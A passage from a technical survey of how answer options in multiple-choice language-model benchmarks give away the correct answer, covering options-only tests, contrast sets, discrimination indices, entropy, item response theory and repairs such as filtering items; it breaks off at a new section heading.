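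Prompting a model may not be enough to show what the options give away in Vaidya and colleagues' items. Without information about how the distractors were made, a model has no basis for choosing the option that shares most with the others, but a classifier trained on a few hundred items could learn that rule. The pipeline lets up to three classes inherit the same description from a common ancestor, so the same key can occur in three items. If a random split put one of them in the training half and another in the test half, the classifier could succeed by memorizing the key. Items that share a description would therefore have to stay in the same half.

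The pizza benchmark is too small for this test. Half of its 112 items leaves 56 for testing, so chance alone could move the score by up to about 11 points either way. Half of the materials benchmark leaves about 1,245 items, which reduces that margin to around 2.4 points.

A high score on the options alone could come from knowledge of the subject as well as from the overlap cue. A model that reads about exactly two crystals with an angle of misalignment could guess that the hidden question is about grain boundaries, then choose the right description because it knows the definition. To separate the two explanations, a tester could sort the items by whether the key has the fewest total differences from the other options or ties with the distractors. The overlap rule helps only on items without a tie, so a model that depended on it would do much worse on the tied ones. Knowing the definition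 would help on both.

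## Whether models use the cues when they can see the question

An options-only test hides the stem, but in ordinary testing the model can read it. Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark normally and 50% with the stems hidden. These scores don't show that cues in the options produced more than half of its correct answers, because a model that could find the correct answer from the options alone may still work it out from the stem when it has one. To find out whether the model used the cues or the stem, a tester has to change the question or the cue and see whether the answer changes.

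### The same problem with sentence pairs

Researchers met this problem earlier in natural language inference (NLI), where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. People who write the hypotheses often hint at the label unintentionally, so a model can guess it without reading the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI, a large collection of premise-hypothesis pairs. It labelled 70% of the test pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences.

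They then picked examples that the hypothesis-only model, or a simple model based on counts of words and phrases, had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the new one put her in the Sahara, which makes it true. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep the old label and get the edited example wrong. RoBERTa, with no further training, averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI pairs, but only 42% on the 50 pairs that the edits had changed from open to implied.

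Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score on partial input is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input, but doesn't prove that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that models trained on complete inputs may still rely on cues in part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

A low score on partial input can also mislead. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset in which each premise and each hypothesis contains a code word, and the combination of the two words determines the label. A model that sees both sentences can easily exploit this cue, but testing it on the hypothesis alone would not reveal the problem. Similarly, the key in a multiple-choice item may repeat a distinctive word from the stem, which an options-only test could never detect. Vaidya and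 colleagues blocked the most obvious form of this cue by keeping words that appear in the options out of their stems.

### Two questions with the same options

A contrast set applies the edited-premise idea to multiple choice. It contains pairs of items with identical options and different stems, and each stem has a different key. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, give an example with the options "the sun" and "rain". One stem asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. If a model ignores the stem and picks "the sun" with probability p, it will do so for both questions. Its expected accuracy over the pair is

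½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

This holds whatever attracts the model to one option, so the test works even for cues that no one has identified.

Balepur and Rudinger built their pairs from 7,611 existing questions in six commonsense and science tests. They linked two questions if the key of each closely matched a distractor of the other, so "rain" in one question could match "rainfall" in another. They then chose the largest possible set of linked pairs in which no question appeared twice, which gave 410 pairs, or 820 questions. Because both options had already served as distractors, they were plausible alternatives. Three annotators compared 50 of the questions with versions that used randomly chosen distractors, and found the distractors from the linked pairs more plausible.

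Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 open models from families such as LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma. With the stems hidden, the models often beat chance on the original questions. With the stems visible, the models ranked in almost the same order on the contrast set as on the original questions. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten, so about three or four of the 66 pairs switched order. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models did not rely on options-only shortcuts when they had the questions.

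The stable rankings show only that no model depended on cues much more than the others did. If every model had gained ten points from cues, removing them would have lowered every score by ten points and left the order unchanged. Comparing accuracy on the original and contrast questions would not show whether models used the cues, because the original questions had two to eight options and the contrast questions all have two, which makes guessing easier. A more direct measure would be the share of pairs in which a model gets both questions right, as in CompoSET's scoring.

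Their method of building the pairs also excluded many items whose options give away the most. A question could enter the contrast set only if its key resembled a distractor elsewhere, which is common for short answers such as "rain" and rare for long, specific ones. CommonsenseQA and QASC, a school science test, supplied 662 of the 820 questions. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with 1,838 questions, supplied only four, yet it is one of the easiest tests to answer from the options alone. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reports that all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA without seeing the questions, where chance is 50%.

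Single-edit distractors would suit a contrast set. The grain-boundary item offers "exactly two crystals", "exactly three crystals", "at least one crystal" and "exactly two alloy crystals". A second stem with the same options could ask for the best description of a triple junction, the line along which three crystals meet, and the key would become "exactly three crystals". The overlap cue points to "exactly two crystals" for both stems, so a model that followed it would get the first item right and the second wrong. Writing such pairs requires a source that defines both things in the same form, which not every ontology does.

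Having a language model rewrite the question would be quicker but would make the results harder to interpret. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer their own version. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with standard errors of about 0.15. A low score could mean that a model ignored the change it had made, or that it rewrote the question badly, left one of the original options correct, and then rightly chose it.

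### Changing the cue and keeping the question

The opposite experiment keeps the stem and edits the cue. Wang and colleagues did this with medical image questions, and the average losses of 3.5 to 6.6 points after they removed a cue hide large differences between models. These are some of the changes in accuracy, in points:

| Model | Key no longer longest | Absolute wording removed | Location or direction cue removed |
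|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −6.3 | −3.7 | −2.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | −9.3 | −3.2 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −5.6 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | −10.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 |

GPT-5.4, the strongest GPT model in the comparison, lost the least. Its loss on the length cue has a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.8, so it may not have used that cue at all. A stronger model may need the cue less because it can answer more questions from the image and the stem. But GPT-5.4 also wrote the edits, so it may have rejected the new distractors more easily than other models did.

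Some edits may have made distractors correct, which would lower accuracy for a different reason. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits medically valid, so such errors could explain only part of the average 6.6-point loss on length. GPT-5.4 should also have chosen distractors that had become correct, unless it recognised its own edits.

For the location and direction cue, only 46 of the 101 pairs had identical stems, images, keys and other distractors. In these pairs, models chose the edited distractor 2.6 points more often, while their choices of the other distractors hardly changed. This is good evidence that an option's wording can change a model's answer when the question is visible, though the effect is small. Wang and colleagues also shortened the key without changing the distractors, which cut the share of answers going to the key by 6.8 points. They hid the question in that test,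 so it shows how attractive the longer key is but not whether models depend on length in ordinary use.

Much larger effects appear when a model scores each option separately. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrase each option, then replaced only the key with the paraphrase to which the tested model assigned the highest probability. On the ARC science questions, accuracy rose by about 8 points for a model with one billion parameters and about 14 points for models with three and eight billion. Rewording only the distractors in the same way lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points. The direction of these changes was expected, because the researchers chose the wording that most favoured the option they were changing, but their size shows how much a model's answer can depend on phrasing even when its knowledge and the question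 stay the same. The overlap cue can't cause this effect, since a model that scores options one at a time never compares them.

### Using the options together with the question

A model can also benefit from the options while still using the question. If a stem asks which number satisfies x³ + x = 30 and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, a model can try each number instead of solving the equation, and find that 3 works.

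Raman and colleagues measured how much 27 models gained from seeing the answer options on 15 benchmarks. Each model answered the same questions twice, once with the options visible before it reasoned and once in free text with no options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options. Guessing accounts for some of this, so they applied the standard guessing formula, which assumes that a model knows the answers it gets right in free text and guesses at random on the rest. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% in free text, which gives an expected score of 83.0% with four options. Nearly every model scored higher with the options than the formula predicts.

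They then subtracted what each model could achieve with only the options. All but one of the models compared still gained from having the question and options together. Accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points when "no other option is correct" replaced the correct option, so seeing the right answer on the list helped the models recognise it.

Part of the 30-to-40-point gap may come from grading. Raman and colleagues counted a free-text answer as correct only if it matched the expected answer under strict rules for numbers and formulas. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compared models that saw the options while answering with models that answered without them and had their answers matched to an option afterward. Accuracy without the options was about the same when a language model did the matching, but much lower when a program matched answers by similarity of meaning. The language model doing the matching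 could itself have used cues in the options, however, so the similar scores don't rule out an advantage from seeing them.

Perturbed distractors may also help a model by showing it which details to check. Someone asked to define a grain boundary might never mention how many crystals it involves. The four options in the grain-boundary item show that the answer depends on the number and type of crystals. They don't reveal the key, but they make the task narrower than recalling the definition. Neither an options-only test nor a contrast set would detect this effect.

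### What models write when the question is missing

The reasoning that models write before they answer gives some evidence of how they use options. For *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur et al. gave 12 models the options without the stems. The models did well, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. One researcher then read 180 written explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B on ARC items, half of them from correct answers, and grouped the strategies into five types:

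- **Recalling facts.** A model chose the statement that living things need energy to survive because it is true in general.
- **Eliminating options.** A model rejected an option in which rabbits eat mice.
- **Finding patterns.** A model noticed that three of the options were non-renewable resources.
- **Guessing the question.** A model worked out what the options were probably about and answered that.
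- **Following a shallow cue.** A model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

Only the last strategy needs no knowledge of the subject. On ARC, explanations that used a shallow cue had about half the odds of reaching the correct answer, after controlling for the other strategies. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure. Shallow cues can be unreliable on questions written by people but still work well on single-edit items, where counting overlaps would often identify the correct answer.

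These findings depend on the explanations reflecting how the models chose, which Balepur et al. checked in three ways. Models usually kept the same answer whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. GPT-5 could tell from an explanation which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted an obvious flaw in 42 items, such as a duplicate option or the word "banana" in a list of scientific aims, the models always mentioned it or changed their answer. The first two checks show that the explanations agree with the answers, but not that the explanations caused them. The third shows that models report obvious flaws, but they might not mention a slight preference for a longer or more central option. Balepur et al. therefore treat the explanations as soft evidence.

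Models' explanations of the same items with the question visible still included recalling facts, eliminating options and looking for patterns. Shallow remarks usually came after a model had solved the problem, as a check on the result. In a question about a turtle's speed, for example, one explanation included the remark that some of the speeds were implausibly fast. If the explanations are accurate, models rely less on shallow cues when they can see the question than when they can't.

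### Is guessing the question a shortcut or a skill?

When a model guessed the missing question and chose the correct answer, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong answer. The models may have seen some of the questions in training, although no guess reproduced a question word for word.

As with the guessed questions in BenchMarker, a match doesn't show that the guess came before the answer. One of Gemini's explanations mixed guessing the question with choosing the answer. Among the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, it identified two possible odd ones out, since trees are the only renewable resource and aluminum is the only metal. Gemini chose trees on the grounds that a question about renewable resources was more likely.

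Gemini's reasoning depended on knowing which resources are renewable, which is what the question tests. It also depended on a sense of what examiners tend to ask, which has nothing to do with resources. Knowing about resources is a reason to give credit for the answer, and Balepur et al. argue on similar grounds that options-only success is not always a flaw. Balepur and colleagues also relied on this reasoning in BenchMarker.

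Whether this reasoning holds depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. If it claims to measure knowledge of school science, a model that recovers the question and answers it has shown some of that knowledge. But if it claims to measure the use of an image or a passage, a good guess is a shortcut, even if it draws on knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that 13 configurations of open models averaged 54.0% on medical image questions without the images and 62.6% with them. A correct answer without the image may reflect real medical knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model can read a scan. The models may still have used the images when they had them, so the 54.0% is again a reason to question the items, but it doesn't show how the models answered with the images.

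From the five diseases offered as options in a HiddenPathQA question, a model could infer that the stem asks what a drug treats, but not which drug, so guessing the question would help little. Any success with the stem hidden would have to come from something else, such as picking the best-known disease.

In single-edit items, by contrast, the options give away the subject but not the definition being tested. Inferring the subject from the options and recalling the definition is therefore evidence of fine discrimination, while counting overlaps is not. The triple-junction question would distinguish these two methods, because only a test-taker who knows the definitions would change the answer.

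## Whether harder items separate models better

New distractors usually lower models' scores, which shows that the items became harder but not that strong models do better on a given item than weak ones. Papers still often offer the drop as proof that the new items discriminate well. Others, like Vaidya and colleagues, point to scores above chance but well below full marks. Those scores show only that something in the items, possibly a cue, helps models find the key.

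### Measuring how well an item separates test-takers

The simplest measure is the upper-lower discrimination index. A tester ranks the test-takers by total score, takes equally large groups from the top and the bottom (often 27% each), and subtracts the share of the bottom group that answers the item correctly from the share of the top group that does:

d = p_U − p_L

The index runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when both groups do equally well. A negative value means weak test-takers do better than strong ones, which often indicates a wrong answer key.

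Suppose a builder replaces the distractors of one item. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Strong group | Weak group | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old distractors | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| New distractors | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Average accuracy falls by 20 points, which might look like a success, but the item now separates the groups half as well.

Difficulty limits the index, which can't exceed twice the smaller of the two groups' average accuracy and average error rate. If the groups average 95% accuracy, the index is at most 0.1, and at 50% it can reach 1. Harder distractors therefore raise the maximum index of a nearly solved item, but they don't ensure that the item discriminates better. An item that nearly every model gets wrong can't separate them well either. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a study of how well language models understand educational tests,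 found that every model did worse than chance at judging which items discriminated better. The study suggests that the models assume harder items discriminate better. A builder therefore can't safely ask a model to pick the most discriminating distractors.

The point-biserial correlation uses all the test-takers instead of two groups:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the mean total score of the models that answered the item correctly, M₀ is the mean for those that did not, s is the standard deviation of the total scores, and p is the share of models that answered correctly. If the invented example has ten strong models with total scores of 80 and ten weak ones with total scores of 40, the correlation falls from 0.44 to 0.20. On a short test, the tester should leave the item out of the total, because otherwise it is partly correlated with itself.

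If the groups are the same for every item, the average index across a benchmark equals the gap between the groups' overall scores. Yang and colleagues' graph-guided distractors lowered the scores of all six models they tested by 10 to 12 points, so the gap between any two models changed by at most 2 points. The questions became harder but, on average, separated the models about as well as before. On Vaidya and colleagues' materials benchmark, the best model scored 33.8 points more than the worst, so the average index is about 0.34 if each group contains one model. A mixture of items that separate the models very well and items with a negative index could produce the same average.

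### Other reasons for a drop in accuracy

Accuracy can fall because the new distractors require finer distinctions, as the builder intends, but also because a distractor is also a correct answer or the wording is ambiguous.

A second correct answer does the most damage to the models that know the subject. By the standard guessing formula, a model that knows the answer to a four-option item with probability c answers correctly with probability 1/4 + 3c/4. If one distractor is also correct and a knowledgeable model picks either correct option half the time, the chance becomes

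1/4 + c/4

The item becomes much harder, but the difference between a strong and a weak model shrinks to a third of what it was. If c is 0.9 for the strong model and 0.4 for the weak one, their scores fall from 92.5% and 55% to 47.5% and 35%, and the item's index drops from 0.375 to 0.125.

Ambiguous wording can have a similar effect, because a model may know the fact but misread the item. For example, the label "child" between Niels and Aage Bohr can be read as "has child" or "is the child of".

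### What BenchMarker found

BenchMarker, the toolkit of Balepur and colleagues, shows how often such flaws occur in real benchmarks. It makes three checks:

- **Contamination.** A program searches the web for the stem and the key, and a language model judges whether the item appears in the results exactly or almost exactly.
- **Shortcuts.** Three models try to answer from the options alone. The toolkit flags the item if they succeed without guessing what the question was.
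- **Writing errors.** Language models judge the item against 19 rules from education research, such as having only one best answer.

The judges agreed with human labels on 71% of the items sampled for contamination and 82% of those sampled for shortcuts. The best single judge of writing errors also reached 82%.

In the audit of 12 benchmarks, the toolkit found 47% of the TruthfulQA items and 45% of the MMLU items online. Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more writing rules and 84% on the rest. Some of this gap may reflect the subjects the flawed items cover, but poor writing can be mistaken for difficulty.

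The flaws also affected rankings. When Balepur and colleagues removed the items with two or more writing errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.927, compared with 0.986 after removing the same number of items at random. The top four models were only about 2 points apart in both versions, so small changes could reorder them. Removing contaminated items or items with shortcuts left the order of all ten models unchanged.

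Discrimination alone doesn't identify flawed items. Balepur and colleagues also used item response theory, which estimates each model's ability together with each item's difficulty and discrimination. Items with writing errors or shortcuts were harder and discriminated better on average, while contaminated items were easier and discriminated less. Keeping only the most discriminating items could therefore retain more of those with writing errors or shortcuts. Items with a second correct answer should discriminate less, but the result combines 19 kinds of writing error, so it doesn't show their separate effect. Many of the other items may also have been too easy to separate these models.

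A comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro shows the problem with model-written distractors most directly. Ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. The share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%. In one item about the change in an element's atomic number, the keyed answer is "zero" and a distractor is "does not change".

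A rough calculation suggests that about half of the 16-point drop comes from fewer lucky guesses and items with a second correct answer, rather than from finer distinctions. By the standard guessing formula, a model that scores 79% with four options knows 72% of the answers and would score about 75% with MMLU-Pro's ten options, a loss of about 4 points. The extra 12% of items with a second correct answer lower the score by about 4 more points, if models that know the answer split evenly between the two correct options. MMLU-Pro also contains different questions, so better distractors may explain only part of the remaining 8 points.

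GoldenSwag, the cleaned version of HellaSwag, shows the reverse effect. The share of items with more than one correct answer fell from 18% to 4%, and the models' average score rose from 78% to 84%.

### Keeping the ranking

Some researchers check new distractors by testing whether models rank in the same order as on an established test. Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, trained a Llama model to write distractors and used it to replace every distractor in MMLU. They then tested 21 open models on both versions, with zero and with five worked examples in the prompt, which gave 42 scores per version. Average accuracy was about 5 points lower on the new version. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 and a Kendall's τ of 0.94, and Byun and Choi conclude that the new distractors keep the discriminatory power of the originals.

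The scores themselves suggest that some of this power was lost. Sorting the 21 models by their original scores without worked examples, and averaging the results in groups of seven, gives these percentages:

| Models | Original MMLU | New distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest seven | 74.15 | 67.55 |
| Middle seven | 63.38 | 57.97 |
| Weakest seven | 45.04 | 42.69 |
| Gap between strongest and weakest | 29.11 | 24.86 |

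The average index fell from 0.29 to 0.25 because the strongest models lost the most. The gap also narrows without the two weakest models, which score close to chance on both versions. Items with a second correct answer would produce this pattern, but so would plausible false distractors that mislead models with partial knowledge.

The change barely affects the rank correlation because the models' scores range from near chance to almost 80%, so any reasonable test would put most of them in the same order. But models with similar scores did change places. Gemma-2-27B, for instance, fell from fourth to seventh in the ranking without worked examples.

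Even a perfect match in rankings would show only that the new test orders models as the old one did. Such a match suits Byun and Choi, who want a cheap substitute for human-written distractors. It is less useful to a test builder who claims that perturbed distractors measure something the old ones missed, since a better test might rank models differently.

### Entropy as a sign of good distractors

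Byun and Choi also measured how uncertain the new distractors made three larger models. If a model gives the four options probabilities p₁ to p₄, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all its probability to one option and 2 when it assigns equal probability to all four. Across three models and four subject areas, the difference in entropy between the old and new distractors was statistically significant in only one of 12 comparisons. But entropy was higher with the new distractors in 11 of the 12, so they probably made the models slightly less certain.

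Higher entropy doesn't show that distractors are better, because a model that splits its probability evenly between the correct answer and another option has an entropy of 1 bit whether that option is a tempting falsehood or a second correct answer. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), 168 combinations of models and prompts answered reading questions that human test-takers had also answered. The entropy of their choices averaged 1.016 on questions that separated human readers poorly and 0.901 on the others, so higher entropy went with worse discrimination.

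### Controlling difficulty with longer paths

Harder items can separate some models better and others worse. *KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) generated history, biology and mathematics questions from a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. It set difficulty by the number of hops in the path behind each question, using one hop at Level 1 and three at Level 3. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 66.3% in history, from 86.2% to 66.5% in biology, and from 84.3% to 79.0% in mathematics.

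Ambiguous items are unlikely to explain these drops, since human experts found more than one correct answer in 5 of 300 Level 1 items and 7 of 300 Level 3 items. Entropy rose with difficulty but stayed below 6% of its maximum even at Level 3. The model was usually confident, including on many questions it got wrong, so entropy hardly reflected the loss in accuracy.

Amanlou and colleagues then tested six models. These are the averages over the three subjects for four of them, in percent:

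| Model | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93.7 | 82.2 |
| Qwen1.5 (1.8B) | 77.5 | 72.3 |
| Gemma (2B) | 42.6 | 34.2 |

GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3 Haiku grew from about 1 point to more than 4, as one would expect when harder questions give strong models room to differ. Its lead over the small Qwen model shrank from 17 points to 14. Whether Level 3 separates models better therefore depends on which models a tester compares. The stems and keys also differ between the levels, so the distractors may not have caused either change.

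The six models ranked in the same order on KNIGHT as on the average of six established benchmarks, which Amanlou and colleagues take as a sign that the questions measure general question-answering ability. But the gaps between the models differed greatly. GPT-4o led Claude 3 Haiku by 18.6 points on the established benchmarks and by 2.8 on KNIGHT. A test can therefore rank models in the same order as other benchmarks and still be much worse at separating strong models.

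### Which wrong answer test-takers choose

Accuracy and the discrimination index treat all wrong answers alike. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measure how the wrong answers spread over the distractors. If pᵢ is the share of wrong answers that went to distractor i, they compute

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The effective number of distractors is 2^H. With three distractors, an even split of the wrong answers gives 3, and a split of 90%, 5% and 5% gives about 1.5. Dividing by the number of available distractors gives a degree of randomness, which is 1 for the even split and about 0.5 for the uneven one.

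The method was applied to 47 questions about force and motion that two groups of physics students in Botswana had answered. The degree of randomness had almost no correlation with the share of correct answers (−0.12 in one group and 0.10 in the other), so whether test-takers share a mistake can't be inferred from a question's difficulty. On seven hard questions with low randomness, about 80% of the wrong answers matched a misconception documented in earlier research.

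High randomness is harder to interpret, because blind guessing and a mixture of different errors can look the same. Diener and colleagues also warn that a wrong answer key or a second correct answer can produce low randomness, as a shared misconception does.

Knowing who chose the popular distractor helps to separate these cases. If the strongest models choose it, the key may be wrong and the builder should recheck it, though it could still be correct. Among students who answered the seven hard questions incorrectly, those with higher total scores were usually more likely to choose the documented misconception. Most scores were very low, so these students were strong only relative to the others.

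Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, extended item response theory to every option. In the basic form of their model, a test-taker of ability θ chooses option k with probability

P(k) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

Here cₖ is the option's general attractiveness and aₖ is its discrimination, which determines how its appeal changes with ability. Comparing an option with the key gives

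P(k) / P(key) = exp((aₖ − a_key)θ + cₖ − c_key)

If a distractor's discrimination is higher than the key's, its advantage over the key grows as models get stronger. A builder could look for such distractors to find items that need checking. A plausible distractor's discrimination usually falls between the key's and those of the weakest options, so it attracts models with partial knowledge. One example is "Saturn" in a science question whose key is "the Sun".

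The full statistical model also accounts for position habits, differences in how confidently language models answer, and guessing on hard items. Fei and colleagues fitted it to 189 language models and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. Knowing which distractor a language model chose roughly doubled the information an item gave about that model's ability, compared with knowing only whether the answer was right. An ability ranking based only on wrong answers correlated at 0.943 with the ranking based on all the data.

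For perturbed distractors, the same method could show whether models go from choosing contradictions to choosing weakenings to choosing the correct answer as their ability increases. It would not show why, because the ability scale comes from the same answers and, like a total score, can partly reflect skill at spotting clues that give away the answer.

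## Repairs and what each one leaves behind

A builder who finds that the options give away the key can discard the worst items, write new distractors, or change the format so that the options matter less. Some repairs deal with a single cue, as the crossed design does with overlap, while others aim to block every way of inferring the key from the options. Most of these repairs were devised for ordinary exams. In a benchmark built from perturbed facts, the distractors must also stay close to the key, because a repair that moves them further away removes the distinction the benchmark is meant to test.

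### Filtering out guessable items

Ovcharov tried to repair the Ukrainian judges' examination by discarding every item on which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the key in at least five of eight options-only attempts. An item without any cue would be discarded by chance 2.7% of the time. The filter kept 8,128 of the 11,990 items (67.8%).

With the stem hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the items that remained after filtering, below the 25% expected by chance. By that measure, the options didn't give away the answers. But GPT-5.6, which played no part in the filtering, still answered 51.5% of the same items correctly without the stem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 49.3%. A habit of favoring certain answer positions can't explain these scores. Gemini's score is probably too low because it ran with little reasoning; on a smaller sample, it scored 6 points higher at its default setting.

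Ovcharov also compared kept and discarded items, using all the kept items for the first column of scores below and a sample of 600 items for the rest. The scores are in percent:

| Model | Kept, stem hidden | Discarded, stem hidden | Kept, stem visible | Discarded, stem visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 78.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 84.5 |
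| Nova Pro | 23.2 | 64.5 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4 | 80.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 |

With the stem hidden, eleven of the twelve other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% on the items the filter discarded, so whatever helped Haiku also helped models from other companies. However, a stronger model can find the key in items where Haiku could not.

The filter is also one-sided, because it removes items that Haiku usually got right and keeps those it consistently got wrong. Items that Haiku got wrong all eight times make up about 43% of the kept set, and in many of them a distractor must be drawing Haiku away from the key. Other models share some of these preferences. Ten of the twelve picked the same option as Haiku between 42% and 53% of the time, when unrelated choices would agree 25% of the time. A model can therefore make some use of cues and still score near chance on the kept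 items, because the attractive distractors offset the gain. SugarCrepe's refinement avoided this problem by discarding items in both directions, although other text models still found cues there.

The high scores could come from memory of the examination, which became public in July 2024. Ovcharov found no sign of this in the hidden-distractor test and made two further checks. In the first, GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end in October 2023, scored only 1.2 points above its position habit. This is consistent with newer models having memorised the examination, but GPT-4o is also a weaker model, which could explain the low score instead. In the second, models saw the question without options and were asked for the official answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 19.4% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 7.8% and GPT-4o in 5.2%. Closer answers went with slightly more success when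 the stem was hidden, but the link was statistically clear only for GPT-4o, which should never have seen the examination. Knowledge of Ukrainian law would explain that pattern better than memory of the items. Testing a strong model trained before July 2024 would settle the matter, but Ovcharov did not have one.

Even where filtering works, it discards useful items. With the stem visible, Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.5% on the discarded items and 74.0% on the kept ones, so the filter removed many items whose law the models had learned. A model that has learned the law can sometimes recognise the true claim without reading the question. Similarly, with perturbed definitions, the filter would discard an item because a model recognised "exactly two crystals" as part of the definition of a grain boundary, which is the knowledge the item tests.

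If the filter model uses overlap as a cue, filtering would also remove items whose distractors change different elements and keep those whose distractors all change the same one, so the benchmark would test fewer kinds of distinction. Otherwise, the cue would remain available to the next model.

Ovcharov advises builders to filter with several models from different companies and accept a smaller yield. BenchMarker similarly uses a majority vote among three models. When Balepur and colleagues repeated the analysis with one model at a time, the comparisons between benchmarks came out much the same, but the results varied from model to model. Several filters should be steadier than one, but today's models can't reveal a cue that only a later model will find. Ovcharov found that models with higher ordinary scores also tended to do better with the stem hidden (a correlation of 0.92 across eleven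 models), though the two strongest models account for much of this. If the trend continues, items will need to be filtered again with each new generation of models.

### True statements as distractors

A model that finds the correct answer because the distractors read like implausible law might fail if every option were real law. Ovcharov tested this on 197 items by replacing the distractors with correct answers to other items from the same area of law, matched for length and type of answer. With the stem hidden, Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. With the stem visible, it fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

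A score that far below chance shows that the options still carry information about the key. Ovcharov had picked replacements that resembled the question, which made the three distractors similar to one another and left the key as the odd one out. Picking replacements that resembled the key reversed the cue, and no selection rule Ovcharov tried brought the score to 25%.

Ovcharov concludes that the new items are as exploitable as the old ones because a model could simply reverse its preference, but the arithmetic supports a weaker claim. A model that avoids the option Sonnet prefers and guesses among the other three would be right on (1 − 0.168)/3 of the items, or 27.7%, well short of the 38.6% Sonnet scored with the original distractors. A model that looked directly for the odd one out might do much better, but Ovcharov reports no such test.

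This repair removes what a near-miss tests. If a true statement about some other right replaces "various everyday transactions" in the item about children under 14, the item can be answered without knowing that the word in the Civil Code is "minor". An ontology can partly solve this, because the definitions of two classes can differ by a single edit, as with the grain boundary and the triple junction, and one can then serve as a distractor for the other. The builder would still have to check that the borrowed definition is false of the class in the question, and many classes have no neighbour that close.

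### Options that only point to the stem

The four-option items in *LEXam* (2025) keep their content in the stem. The options only refer to numbered statements there, and none is longer than 33 characters. With the stem hidden, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did no better than chance, and Ovcharov concludes that this format makes the benchmark immune to shortcuts in the options.

An options-only test hides the statements along with the rest of the stem, so it shows only that the options themselves are uninformative. Any benchmark could get the same result by moving its four options into the stem, numbering them, and offering "i", "ii", "iii" and "iv" as the choices. Models would then score 25% on an options-only test, however badly the statements gave away the answer. Four descriptions of a grain boundary overlap just as much in the stem as in the list of options. A fairer test of this format would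 show the statements and hide only the question about them.

Combinations such as "i and iii" can also create a new cue. If the options are "i", "i and ii", "i and iii" and "ii and iii", statement i appears in three of the four, so a guesser might take it to be true. The two models evidently gained nothing from such patterns, but nobody has trained a classifier on LEXam's options to look for them.

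Combinations suit near-misses better than most repairs do, because each statement can be a different single edit and the model has to judge several of them. But they make wrong choices harder to interpret. With the four options above and "i and iii" as the key, a model that can identify only statement ii as false can rule out two options and guess between the others. A model that chooses "i and ii" has either made two separate errors or guessed.

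### More options

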